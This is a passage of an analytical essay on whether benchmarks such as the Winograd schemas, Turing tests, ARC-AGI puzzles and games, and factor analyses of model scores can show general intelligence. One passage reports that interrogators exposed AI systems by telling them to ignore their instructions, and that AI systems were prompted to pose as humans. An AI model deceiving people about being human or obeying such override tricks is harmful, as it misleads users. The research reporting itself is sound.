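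*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan and colleagues, 2022) accepts that language models had beaten the challenge by 2019, when several scored above 90%, but argues that they had not mastered the common-sense reasoning the challenge was supposed to measure. Two of its authors, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped Levesque develop the challenge, so they were withdrawing a claim about their own test.

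### The five-minute Turing test

In Jones and Bergen's version of the Turing test, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen. After five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was human. The participants, 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers, played 1,023 games that counted. Each system's win rate is the share of its games in which the interrogator picked it as the human, so random guessing would give 50%.

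Some systems received only a basic prompt, with some background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator they were human. Others were also told to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check that interrogators could spot an unconvincing machine.

| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
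|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona clearly passed, since interrogators chose it more often than the real person. But the results are a poor guide to general ability. Giving GPT-4.5 a description of a character doubled its win rate without adding any skill useful outside the game. And GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, even though GPT-4o can write software and explain a legal contract and ELIZA can't.

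The interrogators' questions help explain this. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something bizarre or tried a trick such as telling the system to ignore its instructions, but few did. They most often cited style, such as a typo or a natural turn of phrase, as the reason for their choice. Answers that showed too much knowledge could also reveal a machine.

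In an earlier study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) concluded from similar reasons that intelligence, narrowly conceived, isn't enough to pass. This also casts doubt on whether passing is necessary for AGI, because an AGI that made no effort to hide its knowledge might fail.

The result doesn't contradict Yampolskiy's proof, which concerns a far harder version of the test. The test also has no official pass mark. Turing's criterion was that interrogators should go wrong as often as they would in a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that the requirement often attributed to him, fooling 30% of interrogators after five minutes, comes from a separate prediction about computers around the year 2000.

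Whether a model passes may also depend on who questions it. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed in Finland, and argues that researchers should ask whether it would pass in other social settings. A longer test with expert interrogators would also be harder.

### Mathematics and cheap checking

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until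 "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

AI systems produced other proofs that autumn with less human guidance. In October, an internal Claude model refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long it takes to find a way to make certain logical formulas true. Anthropic says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that the model found the core algorithm with no human input. In September, about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents spent 88 hours finding a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it.

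Those agents worked for a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work. So much effort is useful only if someone can tell which results are right. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If 10,000 agents make independent attempts, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and about ten probably will. A proof-checking program can easily find the successes if the task is to prove a theorem. But for a task like writing a good plan to reform a school, somebody has to pick out about ten good plans from 10,000, most of which may look plausible. Automatic checking also helps in training, because a computer can mark millions of practice attempts.

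Software shows the same advantage. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes how an AI can write tests for a program, try to pass them, see what failed and try again. The tests expose its bad decisions, so those decisions rarely ruin the project. In March 2026, Redwood Research estimated that public models could complete such tasks half the time if they needed few new ideas, even when the work would take a skilled person between a month and several years. These tasks were around 20 times as long as those the same models could manage in a more varied set used by the evaluator METR. Redwood Research had expected a ratio of about four.

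AI still struggled with easily checked tasks when they needed good ideas. In Redwood Research's trials, an AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects. On a research task that was also easy to check, it made only a few days to a little over a week of progress, mostly because it was poor at finding promising ideas and choosing between them.

By October, AI was producing new ideas in mathematics at least. OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, an expert on the conjecture, thinks the proof invents a completely new construction. The models had to be good at choosing what to try, rather than relying on brute force and a checker, because there are far too many possible proofs to try blindly.

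AI has improved more slowly at work that can't be reliably checked. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Someone who thought proving the Riemann hypothesis was AGI-complete would probably have expected a system that could do it to be at least as good at open-ended tasks, such as deciding which products a company should drop. If the gap is as wide as Kapoor and colleagues think, the proof gives little reason to expect that.

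The proofs don't settle Penrose's argument either. Penrose accepted that a computer could derive theorems from fixed rules, but argued that human mathematicians can see truths that no fixed set of rules captures. But even if people have such insight, a machine without it can still do research mathematics at the highest level.

### Why difficulty is a poor guide

Many of these nominations were based on how hard a task is for people. Deep Blue could play chess at Kasparov's level, but during its matches a member of the IBM team had to sit at the board and move the pieces, which a small child could have done. Chess at that level is so hard for people that a machine capable of it had seemed likely to handle ordinary tasks easily.

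In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec's explanation was that animals have been evolving ways to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so these abilities feel effortless to us even though they require enormous computation. Abstract reasoning is recent and we are bad at it, so it feels hard even when it requires little computation, as with multiplying two eight-digit numbers, which a pocket calculator does easily.

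Evolution only partly explains which tasks are easy for machines. Translation and conversation also come naturally to people, but language models became good at them because people had written a vast amount of text to learn from. A task is easier for current AI if there are plenty of examples of it or if a computer can check attempts at it, and neither has much to do with how tiring the task is for a person.

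People have also underestimated how hard some tasks are for machines. In the 1830s, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing automaton must have a person hidden inside because it sometimes lost. He assumed that a machine able to win at all could easily be made to win every time. Shannon pointed out that this was a bad argument, although there was a person inside.

Among similar tasks, how hard people find each one is often a reasonable guide to how hard it is for AI. AI solved school mathematics problems before it solved famous open ones, and a day's programming is usually harder for it than an hour's. Human difficulty is a less reliable guide when comparing different kinds of task. Redwood Research's factor of 20 shows how large the error can be even within technical work. Two tasks might take a person the same time, but one might be much easier for an AI because only that one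 is easy to check.

### Were the experts partly right?

The experts' record looks better when we consider which systems succeeded. Deep Blue was a special-purpose machine, but the more recent successes mostly came from general-purpose language models. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023 with only five examples in its prompt, and it could also translate, write computer programs and pass a bar exam. Later models built on the same approach passed the Turing test. It would be surprising for one method to master all these tasks within a few years if they had as little in common as chess and poetry did for Deep Blue.

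Bar-Hillel was right that some translation requires an understanding of the situation. Programs built only for translation became useful for everyday text but kept making mistakes where such understanding was needed. In *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, Hofstadter (2018) gave one a passage about a couple who own two of everything, "his" and "hers". In French, the word for "his" or "her" depends on the thing owned, so a word-for-word translation loses the point of the passage. A good translator notices this and finds another way to convey it. Language models handle such problems much better, and they have learned something close to the contents of the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought nobody could build.

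Hofstadter no longer finds the early failures reassuring. In an interview quoted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*, he recalls expecting machines to take hundreds of years to come close to the human mind, then watching them reach one supposedly unreachable goal after another, including chess and Go. Someone who sees each solved task only as proof that it was easier than it looked could miss that machines were getting steadily more capable.

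But a general system's success at a task doesn't show that the task requires a general system. General language models can play chess, but chess doesn't require one, because Deep Blue, a specialized chess computer, played it well before they existed. The model that scored above 90% on the original Winograd schemas in 2019 couldn't hold a conversation. The breadth of later models may also come from how companies train them. A model that learns to predict text of every kind will learn translation, common sense and some mathematics together, because people write about all of them.

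The experts' claims therefore seem most defensible as evidence claims about a particular period. Since about 2023, a system that could translate Bar-Hillel's sentence and explain its choice could usually do many other things too. Forecasters can use that pattern as long as companies keep building systems in the same way, but it might not apply to a system built only to translate. Bostrom's version is harder to judge because he allowed that an AI with adult-level language might be "a very short step" from doing everything else. Whether he was right depends on when AGI arrives and how many years count as a short step.

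### Moving the goalposts

Researchers call it the AI effect when people respond to each success by deciding that the task never took intelligence. Shannon anticipated it in 1950 with his remark about narrowing our concept of thinking. Researchers are sometimes right to complain about it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they tend to dismiss it as just computation. That is a bad reason to dismiss a system, because a complete explanation of how brains work wouldn't make people any less intelligent.

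Looking at what people said before a success helps to tell an unfair redefinition from an honest correction. Hofstadter had predicted that a champion chess program would be able to talk about poetry. Deep Blue couldn't, which showed that the prediction was wrong without anyone adding a new requirement. By contrast, suppose a critic agrees that any system that can pass a five-minute Turing test is intelligent, then demands an hour when a system passes. That critic is redefining intelligence unfairly, unless they also admit that their original claim was a mistake.

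Searle dismissed Deep Blue in the same 1996 story, comparing it to a pocket calculator and saying that human intelligence requires consciousness. His objection predated Deep Blue, since he had published the Chinese room argument in 1980.

Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* treated chess as a creative pursuit like music and literature. In 1996 he decided that chess was less lofty, but that music and literature still needed a soul. His change of mind about chess was an honest correction. But his belief about music rested on much the same kind of intuition, so discovering that he was wrong about chess should have made him less sure about music.

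Enthusiasts can also redefine terms unfairly. A company could call its system an AGI because it passed a test that experts once called AGI-complete, while ignoring the other abilities the experts expected such a system to have. Forecasters can guard against both errors by listing, when they name a task, several other abilities that any system capable of it should have. If a system later masters the task, they can check whether it has those abilities.

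### The candidates that haven't fallen

A task that really is sufficient for AGI can't be solved until AGI arrives, so every candidate solved before then must be one that experts were wrong about, however good their other suggestions were. Counting the solved candidates therefore can't show that experts are always wrong about AGI-completeness.

Suppose experts have named 20 tasks that they think only an AGI could do, and they are right about 5. AI systems that aren't AGIs have since mastered 10 of the other 15. Judged by those 10 alone, the experts appear unable to identify such tasks, although a quarter of their original choices were right. Removing those 10 from the list raises the share of correct choices to half.

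Famous lists of failed predictions are also selective, because people enjoy retelling the embarrassing ones and few collect examples of sceptics who turned out to be right. Davis, for example, remembers thinking in 1979 that Hofstadter's prediction about chess was far-fetched.

The candidates already ruled out show that intelligent, well-informed people can be confident that a task requires general intelligence and be wrong, and they show some of the ways this happens. They don't show how many of the remaining candidates do require it. Even if none of the 20 tasks required general intelligence, the same 10 could have been ruled out so far, and the record would look the same to a forecaster.

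## Can a test of learning succeed where a test of skill fails?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", however hard the task. That rules out tests of skill at chess, translation or theorem proving. The only exception he allowed was a task that consists of acquiring new skills across a broad range of other tasks. If he is right, anyone looking for an AGI-complete task should look for a test of learning.

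### How developers can buy skill

Chollet begins with why skill impresses us in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. A machine, however, can become skilled without being a good learner. Its developers can "buy" skill, as Chollet puts it, by writing it into the machine or by giving the machine so much practice that it almost never encounters anything unfamiliar.

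A very simple program could, in principle, master any video game through practice alone. It stores every situation it has seen in the game, along with a good response. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the response. This works because developers can generate as much practice as they like for a video game, but the program would be useless in a game with different rules.

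OpenAI Five beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found strategies within days that reliably beat it.

### A formula for intelligence

In simplified form, Chollet's formula for intelligence as efficient learning is:

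Intelligence = the average, over many tasks, of V × S × G ÷ (P + E)

- V is the value we place on the task. It is zero for tasks we don't care about.
- S is the skill the system ends up with.
- G is the generalization difficulty, from 0 to 1. It is the share of a good solution that the system has to supply for itself, because neither its starting knowledge nor the simplest program that copes with the practice examples contains it.
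- P stands for priors, the share of a good solution that the system contained before it began practising.
- E is experience, the amount of relevant new information the system received while practising, measured on the same scale as P.

The full version also averages over the courses of practice a system might go through, so a system that learns a task only half the time gets a lower score.

Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar card game. For both, P is 0.1, V is 1, G is 0.6 and the skill reached is 0.9. Each practice game offers information worth 0.02 of a good solution. One system absorbs it immediately and needs 10 games, so E is 0.2. The other keeps forgetting and needs 100 games that repeat the same lessons, so E is 2. The fast learner scores 0.54 ÷ 0.3, or 1.8, and the slow one scores 0.54 ÷ 2.1, or about 0.26. A test of skill would rank them equal, but by Chollet's formula the fast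 learner is seven times as intelligent. A third system, whose programmers had written in a complete strategy, would score zero because it would have nothing left to work out, making G 0.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly for real systems, because Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program that does a job, and no general procedure can find that program. He offered the formula as a guide to designing tests, and said that other definitions might be just as valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it.

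### ARC-AGI-1

Chollet's own test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later renamed ARC-AGI-1. Each of its 1,000 tasks is a puzzle with its own rule. The test-taker sees about three pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. In one puzzle, a red shape slides until it touches a blue one. The test-taker then applies the rule to a new grid and must get every square right.

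The design is meant to hold prior knowledge (P) and experience (E) steady. The puzzles need no language or schooling, only ideas that some psychologists think people are born with, such as objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Test-takers see only a few examples of each rule. Chollet also kept 200 puzzles secret so that developers couldn't solve them in advance. But the score is the share of puzzles solved, so it doesn't measure how efficiently a system learned.

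Chollet's evidence about human performance was thin. Three people with high IQs tried the puzzles, and at least one of them solved each.

Language models did very badly. ARC Prize, which now runs the tests and an annual competition, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reported that specialized entries in that year's competition had raised the best score on the secret puzzles from 33% to 55.5%, well short of the 85% target.

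Then, in December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% at about $26 a puzzle. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5% at about $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. ARC Prize concluded that o3 could adapt to unfamiliar tasks in a way earlier models couldn't, but was not AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

The test does seem to have detected a real change when models began to reason at length before answering. Most benchmarks gave less warning of how different these models would be, because GPT-4o could already pass many exams. But ARC Prize acknowledged that a large fraction of the test's puzzles revealed little about general intelligence, and brute-force search had been able to solve up to half of them for years. OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on 75% of the published training puzzles.

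Chollet's definition is hard to apply even to ARC, as a comparison of o3 with a much smaller system shows. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model trained from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It was trained only on ARC puzzles, whereas o3 was first trained on an enormous amount of text. The o3 preview had more skill but also far more experience. Deciding which was more intelligent by Chollet's formula would require measuring how much of o3's training was relevant to the puzzles, and nobody knows how to do that.

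Running cost is a poor substitute for that measurement, because a system that had practised on a million similar puzzles beforehand could be very cheap to run. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, found more than thousandfold differences in efficiency between systems with similar accuracy, but those figures are based on running costs.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as its predecessor, but the rules are more complicated and harder to find by brute force. The human evidence was also better, because more than 400 people took part in testing and ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. The average participant solved about 60% of the puzzles they tried, well below the competition's target of 85%.

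The released version of o3 scored well under 10%, and the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, at a cost that ARC Prize put at 20 cents a puzzle. Systems outside the competition, which could use the largest models, improved faster. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports a score of 75% on the public puzzles in December 2025.

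A year later, the competition entries had caught up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the secret puzzles, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. These systems had to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four modest graphics processors for 12 hours. Several copies of a language model independently write and test programs that transform the grids, and another process inspects and revises their answers.

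This method works partly because ARC puzzles, like the mathematics and software in the previous section, are easy to check. A program that doesn't reproduce the example pairs must be wrong, so the system can discard it without help. A program that does reproduce them may still have the wrong rule, but the check eliminates most bad guesses.

Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, none decisive on its own. That is good engineering, but it is also what Chollet warned about. Developers could not prepare for individual puzzles, which were kept secret, but they all knew the puzzles would involve small coloured grids and had years to build systems for them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly objects that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

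### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions. A player has to experiment to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games.

The scoring is closer to Chollet's definition than it was in earlier versions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, measures efficiency by how many actions a player needs to solve a game it has never seen. An AI system beats the test if it needs no more actions than people do, on average across the secret games. The score accounts for practice during a game but still leaves out what the player learned beforehand.

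OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, OpenAI objected that the official set-up was limiting its models' performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the benchmark even though it had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. The two settings let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these settings.

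ARC Prize now reports results under two set-ups. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and the alternative also preserves its reasoning. The September results for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December results for the other two models come from Faisal.

| Model | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
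| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard set-up, 81.2%. The best entry in the offline competition scored 72.56%, and nobody won its grand prize.

The standard set-up makes it easier to compare companies' models on equal terms. Preserving the model's reasoning seems fairer for comparing AI with people, since a person playing the game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. This general feature also helps with other long tasks, so the improvement is hard to describe as skill that OpenAI built specifically for these games.

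That defence is harder to assess for larger additions. NVIDIA (2026) put Claude Opus 5 inside an agent system that manages its memory and tools, and reported that the model's score rose from 30% to 100%. We can fairly count the system as part of the AI if it would help as much with unfamiliar office work, but if it contains strategies for exploring small grid games, its engineers did some of the learning.

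GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000 to test with notes only and $19,000 with its reasoning preserved. More thinking often made the test cheaper because the model solved the games in fewer moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize noticed that the model had turned the unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves, which is very different from copying the response to the most similar stored situation.

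### Was a high score ever supposed to mean AGI?

In 2019 Chollet suggested that a system with human-level performance on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations, including tasks that normally take human-level reasoning. He thought its range of application would be close to that of human cognition. This is nearly a capability claim, but he called it "highly speculative" and compared it to the old hope that progress in chess would lead to broader abilities. He also listed among the test's weaknesses that nobody had established whether a good score predicted anything else.

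Later statements were more cautious about what success would mean. In 2024, Chollet and colleagues called ARC the most important unsolved AI benchmark in the world, because it tried to measure "the essence of intelligence", and promoted the competition as a way to make progress towards AGI. When o3 passed 85% that December, though with far more computing than the competition allowed, ARC Prize wrote that the test was "not an acid test for AGI". By 2026, ARC Prize described the series as a measure of the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. On that view, a low score shows that a system falls short of AGI, but a system with a high score may still have gaps that the test doesn't detect.

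Critics understandably accuse ARC Prize of moving the goalposts. It put "AGI" in the test's name, offered large prizes for beating it, and responded to each success with a harder version. The next, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027.

ARC Prize said it had already stated dozens of times in 2024 that the test was not proof of AGI, and it had been working on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022, long before o3 existed. This seems a good answer to the charge of changing the rules after losing. The 2019 suggestion still looks too strong, though. Systems now exceed the average person's score on ARC-AGI-2, but Chollet would not infer from this that they can learn nearly everything people can.

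ARC Prize currently defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. GPT-6 Astra met the efficiency requirement for small games that a person can finish in one sitting. Learning a trade takes months and involves remembering earlier mistakes, picking up unwritten rules and noticing when old habits no longer work. Success at the games is some evidence that a system could learn a trade, but the games don't test that ability.

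Failure at a necessary task can rule out AGI today without indicating how long the failure will last. A forecaster who saw leading models score below 1% in the spring of 2026 could reasonably have concluded that they weren't AGI, but would have been wrong to conclude that human-level performance was years away. GPT-6 Astra reached it by September. Part of the earlier gap between models and humans had come from how the examiners set up the test.

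### When nobody can find a task that AI fails

Chollet instead proposed a criterion that doesn't depend on any particular test. ARC Prize wrote in its discussion of o3 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI.

By this standard, AGI hasn't arrived as long as someone can create a task that people find easy and AI fails. Anyone can try at any time, and one such task is enough. In December 2024, ARC Prize could point to puzzles that people found straightforward but o3 had failed, even at a cost of thousands of dollars each. The criterion also avoids the problem of naming a sufficient task, because beating an old test is never enough when critics can always bring a new one.

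The criterion does not specify any task in advance, because it identifies AGI by the absence of any counterexample, and nobody can list all the possible counterexamples beforehand. A forecaster in 2019 could have adopted it without knowing that the relevant task would be coloured grids in 2024 and games without instructions in early 2026.

Showing that no suitable task exists is also hard. If ten designers search for a week and find none, there may be none to find, or the designers may not have been imaginative enough. To make a usable forecast, someone would have to specify the search. For example, 50 designers might have three months to find 20 tasks that at least 80% of ordinary adults can do and the best AI system can't. A forecaster could then estimate when such a search would first fail, but the date would depend on the numbers chosen and on who the designers were.

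ARC's history suggests that lasting tasks are getting harder to find. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before o3 beat it. Competition entries beat ARC-AGI-2 after about 21 months, and systems with more computing power beat it sooner. ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months against models that could keep their reasoning. These are only three tests, beaten under different conditions, so they are weak evidence of a trend. Each was also clearly easy for people and hard for AI when it came out, so the shorter times don't show that people can no longer devise such tasks.

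The criterion also depends heavily on the word "easy". Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 will focus on inventing new ideas. If most people can't do this, AI's failure at it won't count against AGI under Chollet's criterion, though it may matter a great deal for science. Other tasks are easy for people but take a long time. Most people who share an office for six months learn which colleague to ask about what, and testing whether an AI system can do the same might take six months. Designers who look only for tasks they can check in an afternoon could run out of ones that AI fails while it still can't do some slower tasks that people find easy.

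### Letting judges choose the tasks

A related approach is to choose the tasks only after developers have finished the AI system. Chollet suggested a version of this in 2019. Developers would train a system on one game. An outside examiner would then write several new games with different rules and measure how much practice the system needed to learn each one. The developers would know the procedure in advance, but not the games.

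Long adversarial Turing tests give judges similar freedom. The judges are experts who know where AI systems tend to fail, and they have hours to look for those weaknesses. They might teach the hidden partner an invented board game, play a few rounds, change a rule and see whether the partner adapts. In the five-minute Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed, most interrogators made small talk. Some questions on the forecasting site Metaculus require a long adversarial test.

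The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor agreed on detailed rules for a Turing test when they made a bet in 2002. Three judges each interview the machine and three people, for two hours apiece. To pass, the machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human and also do well when the judges rank all four by how human they seem.

In 2026, the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed the Turing-AGI test, which doesn't require an AI to deceive the judge by hiding what it knows or pretending to type slowly. The test-taker, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a video-calling program. The judge designs several days of work without announcing it beforehand. For example, the test-taker might first train as a call-centre operator, then take real calls and get feedback. This tests learning as well as skill.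 The AI passes if it does the work as well as the professional.

These designs work well against preparation for a known test, because developers can't store answers to questions a judge hasn't written yet, or practise for a job without knowing which job it will be. But developers can still prepare for the kinds of questions and jobs that judges tend to choose. If the first ten judges all pick call centres and bookkeeping, developers can train for those, so the eleventh judge will have to pick a different kind of job.

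Even an original judge can sample only a few tasks. A system that fails at one job in ten has a 35% chance of passing ten randomly chosen jobs (0.9¹⁰). Reducing that chance below 5% would take 29 jobs. If each job lasts three days, that means 87 days of testing, unless copies of the system work in parallel. Judges who look for weak points can do better than random selection, because they may find a failure on the first day. But then nobody can estimate the system's failure rate from a pass, because the result depends on how well the judges searched.

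Someone must therefore decide who judges. A researcher who studies language models would find weaknesses that a call-centre manager would miss, but might accept service that the manager would consider poor. If the AI company chooses the judges, it has a reason to prefer undemanding ones, while a committed sceptic might keep testing the system until it fails. People would fail too if a judge could choose any job and keep trying, so the rules have to limit what judges can try.

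The pass mark is just as important, and Ng's comparison with a skilled professional doesn't define it precisely. An AI might match an average call-centre operator but fall well short of the best one. It might also do better than either on 95% of calls, but promise a customer a refund that the company doesn't offer on another. Two forecasters who both predict that AI will pass Ng's test by 2030 could disagree about whether such a system had passed.

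## Does mastery of many different tasks show general intelligence?

Ng's judge may choose the wrong jobs to set. One alternative is a battery of different tests, all of which a single system must pass. Systems passed earlier candidate tests with methods suited to each one, such as search for chess and a well-chosen persona for the five-minute Turing test. A system facing many unlike tests would need a different method for each.

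Suppose a forecaster gives a new system a 10% chance of being an AGI. An AGI would pass every test, and a system without general intelligence has a 30% chance of passing any one test through some trick. If the new system passes one test, the chance that it is an AGI rises to 27%. If it passes five and the tricks are unrelated, the chance rises to 98%, because a system without general intelligence would pass all five only about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). But if all five tests are written exams, one trick might work for all of them, such as training on millions of past questions. In the extreme case, any system that passes one exam passes them all, and the chance stays at 27%.

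Developers can also combine tricks. Ten specialized programs, plus a short one that recognizes each test and runs the right program, would pass a battery of ten tests but could do nothing else. So passing a battery is good evidence of general intelligence only if it predicts success at tasks outside the battery.

### Why a few tests tell us a lot about people

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated, so a few tests can predict performance on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in 1904 and proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, explains it.

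Researchers measure the pattern's strength with the first principal component, the weighted total of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r (0 for unrelated scores, 1 for scores that rise together perfectly), the first component of k tests captures (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k of the variation. For ten tests, that is 10% if the scores are unrelated and 55% if every pair correlates at 0.5.

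In people, the general factor, g, usually explains 40–60% of the variance in cognitive test scores, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Krakauer also cites evidence that g scores from different test batteries correlate above 0.95, so the choice of battery hardly matters.

Psychologists disagree about the cause. Spearman thought of g as mental energy, but Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations could arise without any general ability. If the mind had 100 unrelated small processes and each test drew on a random 50 of them, any two tests would share about 25. Their scores would then correlate at about 0.5, and ten such tests would give the same 55%.

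Whatever its cause, g describes how people differ and leaves out abilities that everyone has. Nearly all adults can remember what they did yesterday, so this ability adds little to the differences in their scores. But a machine without it would hardly count as an AGI.

The scores of a group of machines could show an almost perfect general factor even if none of the machines were general. Suppose a program that plays only chess, draughts and Go runs on ten computers of different speeds. The faster computers would play all three games better, so one factor would account for nearly all the variation in scores, but none of the computers could do other tasks, such as reading a sentence.

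### The general factor in language models

Language models show a pattern like Spearman's when researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor, but they thought it reflected achievement more than intelligence because it looked like acquired knowledge. Earlier that year, Burnell and colleagues had found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) in a sample of only 29 models.

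In 2024 Ruan and colleagues predicted how models would do on new tasks by combining components like these with scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) compared this method with others on a much larger sample.

Other recent analyses appear in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The percentages below aren't strictly comparable because the studies used different methods and models.

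| Study | Sample | Share explained by the main factor | What was left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | 66% | Little sign of a separate ability to solve new problems |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | No second factor strong enough to keep |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation* | A large collection of benchmark results | Almost 70% | Up to two more factors |
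| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | 72% of what five factors explained together | A second factor, strongest on harder tasks such as tracking shuffled objects |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | A split between hard reasoning and more routine calculation and coding |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores on benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half | A weak second component, on which Claude models score highest |

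Some of the correlation arises because newer models are better at almost everything. To allow for this, Krakauer compared each score with the trend for models released around the same date. Models that beat the trend on one benchmark still tended to beat it on the others, and the main component still explained 77% of the variation.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides a growing specialization. Once he removed that factor, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, averaging −0.24. But arithmetic alone would produce an average of about −0.25, because a model's five scores, measured against its own overall level, have to roughly cancel out.

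Krakauer also cites a drop in the main component's share, from 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among four later ones. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to show that the factor is breaking up.

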